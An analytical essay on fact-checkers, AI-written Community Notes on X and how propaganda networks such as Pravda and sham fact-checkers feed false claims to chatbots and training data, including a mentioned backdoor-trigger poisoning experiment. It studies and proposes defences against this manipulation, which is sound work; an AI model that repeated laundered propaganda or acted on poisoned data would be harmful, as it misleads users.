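X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, and they now write most of the notes people see. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, one program, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. X's parent company built it on its Grok models and has published the code. People still rate every note, and the Community Writer has to use the same public interface as the other programs.

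A new AI writer must pass three checks on its latest 50 notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open a working page, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as not abusive. Another model predicts whether people will find the notes helpful, based on whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks depends on who published the cited page, so a link to the GFCN would pass as easily as one to a court record.

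The Community Writer also has its own filters. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so that a note can't describe a photograph as old unless the source shows the same photograph. The main filters predict whether raters will like the note. The company trained one of the two writing models on notes that people had found helpful. This should make the model's notes clear and neutral, but it might also make the model favour sources that both camps recognise over better ones that few raters know, such as a small local fact-checker.

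R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives the best available picture of the sources that AI notes cite. The institute, a free-market think tank, analysed 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Every one contained a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact were among the most cited sources. About 1.5% of the links went to Al Jazeera, which *NewsBench* classes as state-controlled. The data end before the Community Writer became dominant, so it may cite different sources.

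X showed 18.0% of these AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found the reverse in a three-month field test of their own AI writer. X showed 13.07% of the writer's 1,614 notes and 18.02% of human notes on the same posts.

Timing explains much of the difference. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes on posts that had both, and the typical human note got more than twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters of all outlooks preferred the AI notes on average, though the preference was weakest among right-leaning raters. R Street's comparison has the opposite problem, because its human notes covered many posts that AI writers never saw or chose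 to skip.

All these results measure approval, so an AI note that repeats a fact-checker's mistake in neutral language, with a working link, could do very well. If one program writes half the notes, its choice of fact-checkers matters more than any human contributor's. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI programs submit notes, although people may use AI to help write them.

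### What fact-checkers report and what the EU requires

Fact-checkers often can't see what a platform does with their verdicts. Botan's *Accountability in name only* (2026), in the HKS Misinformation Review, compared platforms' transparency reports with a survey of expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. It found that fact-checkers remain peripheral to how platforms make decisions and have limited insight into how their work influences those decisions. If a fact-checker doesn't know how many copies of a post the platform's software demoted, it can't tell how much damage a wrong verdict did.

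Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (HKS Misinformation Review, 2026). The fact-checkers saw Community Notes and AI writers as useful additions that could not replace professionals. They would lose work and income if replaced, so their opinion isn't neutral, but a review of 21 studies gives it some support. The review, by Brandtzaeg and others in the same journal, found that neither professional nor community fact-checking does well on trust, scale and impact together.

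EU law does not require platforms to use fact-checkers, but the Digital Services Act requires those with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. They must also do this before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This could apply if Meta replaced its European fact-checkers with notes. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

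A separate Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which the EU brought under the Act in July 2025, does mention fact-checkers. Platforms that accept the relevant commitments promise to cooperate with fact-checkers across the EU, pay them fairly and use their work consistently. But signing is voluntary, and platforms can choose which commitments to accept. X left an earlier version in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

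The Act's rules on complaints may do more to help users when a fact-checker rates their true posts "false". A platform that demotes a post for breaking its terms must explain why and offer a free complaints procedure. The user can then go to an outside dispute body, though its decision isn't binding. Europeans can therefore challenge a demotion without relying only on the fact-checker that made the mistake.

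### When a fact-checker's independence is in dispute

Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister ignored a warning about a dam, and a certified fact-checker with a large government grant rates the report "false". A platform that uses a certified list like Meta's demotes the report and every copy of it. The platform has no way to adjust for the grant, and the minister's own statement is exempt from checking.

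Under crowd scoring, someone proposes a note that cites the fact-checker. Government supporters rate it helpful and opposition supporters don't, so the note never appears and the report keeps circulating. This is the better outcome if the report is true, but if it is false, readers get no warning. In effect, crowd scoring withholds notes whenever the main camps disagree about a source, which protects people from a captured fact-checker but also lets either camp block an honest one.

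The EFCSN has suggested ways to combine the two to the Oversight Board. A platform could publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically, give their ratings more weight, or have them review one another's notes. Automatic publication would bring back the main weakness of the certified list, but with less damage, because Meta doesn't demote posts that get a note. Review by another fact-checker is more promising if the reviewer has a different owner and funders and looks at the evidence.

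A platform could also set separate tests for adding a note to a post and for demoting the post. Any certified fact-checker could propose a note, and raters from different camps would decide whether it appears. The platform would demote a post only if a rival fact-checker had confirmed the verdict, or if the original fact-checker had no stake in the claim and had published evidence that others could check. Urgent warnings, such as those about fake evacuation orders, would need a faster route. This system would be slower and more expensive than Meta's present one, and nobody appears to have tested it at scale.

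State pressure weakens both approaches. A fact-checker has an office, named staff and often a licence, so a government knows whom to threaten. Community Notes contributors are harder to intimidate one by one because they are anonymous and there are many of them. But a government can open thousands of accounts, and if it can learn who rated what, it can work out people's political opinions from their ratings. Frightened contributors may stop rating, and both of the "camps" that the software finds may then consist of government supporters.

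The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of repressive countries with weak civil societies until it could show that contributors' identities were safe. It also wanted to see Meta's criteria for choosing countries. In its *Community Notes PAO* of June 2026, Meta accepted that recommendation only in part. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* that Meta's test in the region includes El Salvador and Venezuela. Venezuelan authorities jailed people over social media posts after the disputed 2024 election, so contributors there have reason to want more than a promise of anonymity.

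In such places, a platform may do better with certified fact-checkers who work from abroad, as Factnameh does for Iran. They are harder to arrest, but they are further from the evidence and may depend on foreign grants. The platform should pay them without letting the country's government choose them, and keep their notices visible even when local raters vote against them. It should be slower to demote posts on their word alone, since a government will call any mistake by an exiled fact-checker proof of foreign interference.

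## How fact-checking authority is faked or captured

A government that dislikes an exiled fact-checker's verdicts can wait for it to make a mistake, set up its own organisation that looks like an independent fact-checker, or pressure the people who fund and staff the real ones. The last two can change what an AI system tells its users even if the government has no access to the system.

Laundered authority is the credibility that a claim or organisation gains by passing through intermediaries that look independent but are not. In fact-checking, the process has four steps:

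1. An organisation takes on the look of a fact-checker, with a code of principles, verdicts and perhaps a list of international members.
2. Friendly news outlets cite its verdicts as the findings of outside experts.
3. Neutral pages, such as Wikipedia articles, cite those outlets.
4. An AI system finds all these pages and counts them as separate support.

The Wikipedia editor in the third step may be honest, but if the article relies on the outlet and the outlet relies on the fake fact-checker, the three pages contain only one piece of evidence.

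### Documented cases of each step

War on Fakes and the GFCN, which Van Zandt describes as imitating independent verification organisations, are examples of the first step. Russia has also imitated crowdsourced checking. Asmolov describes Coronafake, a state-sponsored project that got people to collect news reports contradicting official accounts of the pandemic. He also quotes Andrey Kondrashov, the head of TASS, as saying that the GFCN uses AI to identify false information, but treats this as a statement of intent because it doesn't show that such a system fully works.

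TASS took the second step when it reported a GFCN "investigation" as news. The Pravda network can then republish such stories. It consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

For the third step, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 79% of the links, and the English edition had 133. The count doesn't show how many links supported something false, since many were in biographies and chronologies of the war. DFRLab and its partner CheckFirst also found 153 Community Notes that linked to the network, but most did so to expose it.

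DFRLab's parent, the Atlantic Council, says the links expose people to pro-Kremlin messages through chatbots trained on Wikipedia. This is plausible, but DFRLab's own test showed only that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity reproduced content from a Pravda site without warning users about it. The chatbots could have got that content without Wikipedia.

The fourth step appears in a false story from June 2025, which claimed that Chinese cargo planes had carried military aid to Iran. NewsGuard found that six of 11 chatbots repeated it, and that Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports". Several reports of something that never happened are unlikely to be independent, although different people could have misread the same flight data. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repeated text swayed models more than additional sources did, which suggests why repeating a false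 story works.

No published study appears to have traced a fake fact-checker's verdict through all four steps into an AI answer. The closest known case involves a fake human rights group.

### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. The foundation, which the United States and the EU have sanctioned, presents itself as a charity that investigates persecution and censorship. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested AI models on 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

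The researchers questioned models from five companies in English, German and French. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* puts the total at 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that a sanctioned organisation was behind the material, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat.

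Here the models cited the fake organisation directly, so the case shows that the second and third steps are sometimes unnecessary. It doesn't show how often ordinary users get such answers. OpenAI said its model was retired and had been available only to developers, and Mistral said its finished product has checks that the raw model lacks. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blogger's critique, argues that the questions were leading and that Demos did not show that Russia had designed the pages to fool AI. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, does show that more than 50 companies sell "generative engine optimisation", the practice of making pages more likely to appear in AI answers.

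### The dispute over the Pravda network

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimates that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of the network's sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Many researchers therefore suspect that the network is writing for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. NewsGuard now says the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims. It also says leading chatbots repeat false claims 35% of the time on average, but that figure covers controversial news in general, and NewsGuard uses it to advertise its own chatbot.

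*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reports a very different result. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's test, three concerned false claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for 416 answers in total.

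Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and about 14 of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used them to support a false claim in four. Of the other 30, one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and a third presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 citations, and the obscure questions 20.

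Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is probably a "data void", a subject that reliable sources have written little about. If nobody else has written about an invented training ground in Odesa, a search for it will find the site that invented it. They argue that a campaign aimed at such gaps would focus on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies almost everything.

The study's evidence that data voids play a role is stronger than its evidence against manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting any of them. Lawfare describes the two working together when a false story saturates fringe sites and chatbots then find little else on the subject. The study was also small. Its 416 answers came from only 52 combinations of question and chatbot, and most of the chatbots nearly always repeated their answers.

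A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026), used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all less than eight months old. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

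The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the beginning, analyse it accurately somewhere and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots were also less likely to fail completely than search engines, whose first page of results sometimes contained only false accounts. AI summaries above search results did worse than either. So people worried about propaganda are not necessarily safer using an ordinary search engine.

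Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers included useful context. NPR also tested only in English, but its strict definition of success makes the result more impressive. Meta AI, for example, didn't get credit for an answer that repeated a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

### Why the results differ

Two other studies counted citations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers to 300 queries in five languages, and the wording of the question affected the rate. FDD, an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about wars and tensions involving Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan (*AI-Amplified Narratives*, 2026). It counted Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as propaganda, and told the chatbots to cite their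 sources every time.

| Test | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeated the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Obscure and well-known false claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 300 queries in five languages | Cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
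| FDD, late 2025 | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Cited "state-aligned propaganda" | 57% |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from one fake charity | Endorsed or legitimised the claim | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent false stories | Did not fully debunk the story | About 25% |

An answer that quotes a Pravda article and explains why it is false would count against a chatbot in the two citation studies but in its favour in NPR's test. The choice of questions matters just as much. A chatbot can find plenty of rebuttals to a famous falsehood, but may find only the original lie if the falsehood is obscure. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using questions designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing its full set of questions or coding rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from the questions.

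Chatbots have probably improved as well. NewsGuard's test found debunkings in about half of answers and NPR's in about three-quarters, though the two tests used different questions and scoring. These figures don't measure an ordinary user's chance of receiving propaganda, because the researchers chose questions likely to elicit it.

### Propaganda in training data

A developer can block a known propaganda site from searches, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive had 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl has about two billion items, so 40,000 pages in one crawl would make up about one in 50,000 items.

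DFRLab goes too far in saying that propaganda has already compromised training data. It gave a large Meta model the start of an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Most Pravda articles were too recent to be in the model's training data. Reciting an article when prompted with its opening also doesn't show that a model would present its claims as true.

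DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about a war that thousands of other sources describe is probably much harder.

In languages with few other sources, ordinary state media may be a bigger influence than fake networks, and tests in English will miss most of that influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and found that such material made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. It also found that retrieving state media written for foreign audiences made a model's answers differ more between languages.

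### Pressure on real fact-checkers

Faking a fact-checker takes work, whereas an established one already has readers and certification. Someone can capture it by threatening its income or staff, without having to buy it.

In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, 56.9% of respondents got at least half of their revenue from one source. Meta's average share of revenue was 34.3%, down from 45.5% a year earlier. The survey's averages for all the sources add up to about 128%, probably because they leave out organisations that skipped a category. If so, 34.3% overstates Meta's share of the field's income.

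A funder has power over a fact-checker mainly because it can withdraw its funding. In 2025, 18.2% of fact-checkers surveyed lost an agreement with a technology platform, and three-quarters called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. AI companies could gain similar power if they began paying for fact-checks, as publishers want them to. For now, the complaint is that AI summaries are undercutting fact-checkers' business, as IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan told the network's 2026 conference, according to Jacobson.

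Among respondents, 29.2% reported pressure, restrictions or interference from governments, and 20.4% faced legal action over their journalism. A report of pressure can be a sign of independence rather than capture, because a government has little reason to threaten a fact-checker that already obeys it. An AI system that lowered a fact-checker's weight for reporting threats would help the government reduce that fact-checker's influence.

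Successful pressure on fact-checkers may make them stop covering a topic before it makes them publish wrong verdicts. The share of surveyed fact-checkers covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and coverage of every other topic fell too. The network can't tell whether they lacked money or chose to narrow their work. An AI system that examines only published verdicts would miss the decline in either case.

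Democratic governments also put pressure on fact-checkers. In December 2025, the US State Department told staff to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which admit skilled workers, had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. NPR's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* quotes the memo as targeting anyone "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of protected expression in the United States. In a statement carried by VERA Files' *IFCN statement on U.S. visa restrictions targeting fact-checkers* (2025), the IFCN replied that fact-checking adds to public debate and censors nobody.

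A federal court ruled against the policy in July 2026. Masnick's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) welcomed the ruling and argued that private fact-checkers cannot censor anyone in the legal sense. But *Judge Boasberg BLOCKS Trump visa policy* (2026), from The Right Scoop, a conservative blog that supports the policy, quotes Fox News as saying the judge had granted only a temporary stay. The government could still appeal.

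Conservatives have a reasonable complaint about some of the visa policy's targets. They say the Global Disinformation Index, a rater that received federal money under President Biden, drove advertisers away from right-wing outlets. That justifies scrutiny of government-funded ratings, but it is a poor reason to refuse a visa to somebody who once checked rumours about vaccines. The policy also gives foreign fact-checkers who hope to work in America a reason to avoid offending its government, though nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

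### Accusations as a tactic

In October 2026, articles used the published accounts of Faktoje, an Albanian fact-checker, to attack it and questioned its financial management. Its director, Klodiana Kapo, also faced attacks. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) says that critics across Europe regularly take fact-checkers' funding pages and grant lists out of context but rarely disclose who pays them. It still wants its members to keep publishing this information.

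An accusation is evidence of capture only if captured fact-checkers face it more often than independent ones. Suppose that 60% of captured fact-checkers and 50% of independent ones face articles about their funding. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so one article should raise a 10% risk of capture to about 12%. If 20 websites reprint the article and a system counts each copy separately, it will put the risk at 81%. Whoever controls those websites can choose which fact-checkers the system ignores.

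The real ratio could even be below 1. Fact-checkers that investigate powerful people make more enemies, and those that publish their finances give their enemies more material. If certification required a fact-checker to list its grants, a system learns almost nothing new from finding a grant on that list. But a contract that lets the funder veto articles would be strong evidence of capture, whoever found it.

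Ignoring all accusations would be just as easy to exploit. A captured fact-checker could call every critic part of a coordinated campaign, and the GFCN already dismisses Western fact-checkers as biased. The system should treat "this fact-checker is captured" as another claim to investigate. It should count reprints of an accusation once, read the documents and check whether the fact-checker's verdicts have changed. Meanwhile, it should keep the fact-checker's weight roughly the same.

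### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is for the AI system to check a certifier's official list. It should match the web address as well as the name, since imitators often choose similar names. But the list can't show whether a funder has privately threatened a fact-checker, and requiring a listing would exclude honest fact-checkers that never applied.

Tracing citations deals with laundered authority more directly. The system follows each page's sources until it reaches an original document, witness or unsupported assertion, and counts those origins. If a Wikipedia article cites a Pravda page that copied TASS, and TASS cites the GFCN, the system counts one origin. This takes time and fails when a page doesn't show its source. An assistant that must answer in seconds could trace popular rumours in advance and treat pages with no visible source as possible copies.

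Some developers remove propaganda from the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions. Filtering known sites is simple, but new ones can appear faster than officials list them. It also lets governments decide part of what a model is trained on, which would seem much more troubling if the Russian or Indian government chose the sites.

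Filling data voids avoids that problem. Some chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published its articles, so a quick fact-check can help even if nobody removes the original lie. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query finds few good sources. An assistant that receives this warning should be cautious, but it shouldn't call the claim false on that basis, because a true story like the one about the 52 apps may also start with one small outlet.

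Dated reliability records would help a system detect when a fact-checker changes. Suppose a fact-checker was right about 45 of 50 settled claims before it was sold and 5 of 10 afterward. A combined score of 83% would hide the drop from 90% to 50%. But ten cases are very few, so the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The system should therefore apply the old score only to old verdicts and use a wider range of uncertainty for new ones.

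A change of owner should trigger a review, even if the fact-checker has made no mistakes. The EFCSN requires members to report significant changes within a month, so a developer could start with those reports and with company registers. Reviewing every loss of funding or staff would be impractical, since 38.3% of respondents to the IFCN's survey cut full-time staff in 2025. A review should not automatically lower the fact-checker's weight, because that would give owners another reason to hide a sale.

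AI companies should publish their weighting rules and let fact-checkers appeal. Otherwise, a fact-checker that disappears from an assistant's answers can't tell whether it made a mistake, blocked the wrong crawler or annoyed the company. Published rules are easier to game, though, and a hostile group could flood the company with appeals. The company could keep its methods for detecting copied sites private while publishing what counts as evidence and the date and reason for each change. People who did not set the original weight should decide the appeals, and repeat appeals should require new evidence.

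### Who checks the certifier

An AI system that accepts any "international network of fact-checkers" as a certifier would accept the GFCN, so AI systems have to judge certifiers too. Having another body certify the certifiers wouldn't solve this, because the systems would then have to judge that body.

The solution is to test certifiers against evidence that doesn't depend on them. A certificate is useful if sound fact-checkers are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. If 45% of sound fact-checkers and 15% of unsound ones hold it, holding it has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of soundness.

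An AI company could estimate how certified and uncertified fact-checkers differ in accuracy by choosing 30 of each and re-examining 20 old verdicts from each fact-checker, using court records, official data and other evidence that has appeared since. At two hours per verdict, the 1,200 verdicts would take 2,400 hours, somewhat more than a year's work for one person. The reviewers shouldn't know which fact-checkers are certified, and the sample should include claims that owners or funders would have wanted to suppress.

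The company should also look for favouritism in the certifier's decisions. The IFCN, which helps to finance many of its signatories, could publish separate renewal pass rates for organisations it funds, those with a seat on its board and all others. A higher pass rate for the first two groups wouldn't prove favouritism, since stronger organisations may win more grants and seats. Outside assessors could test for it by re-marking a sample of applications with the names removed.
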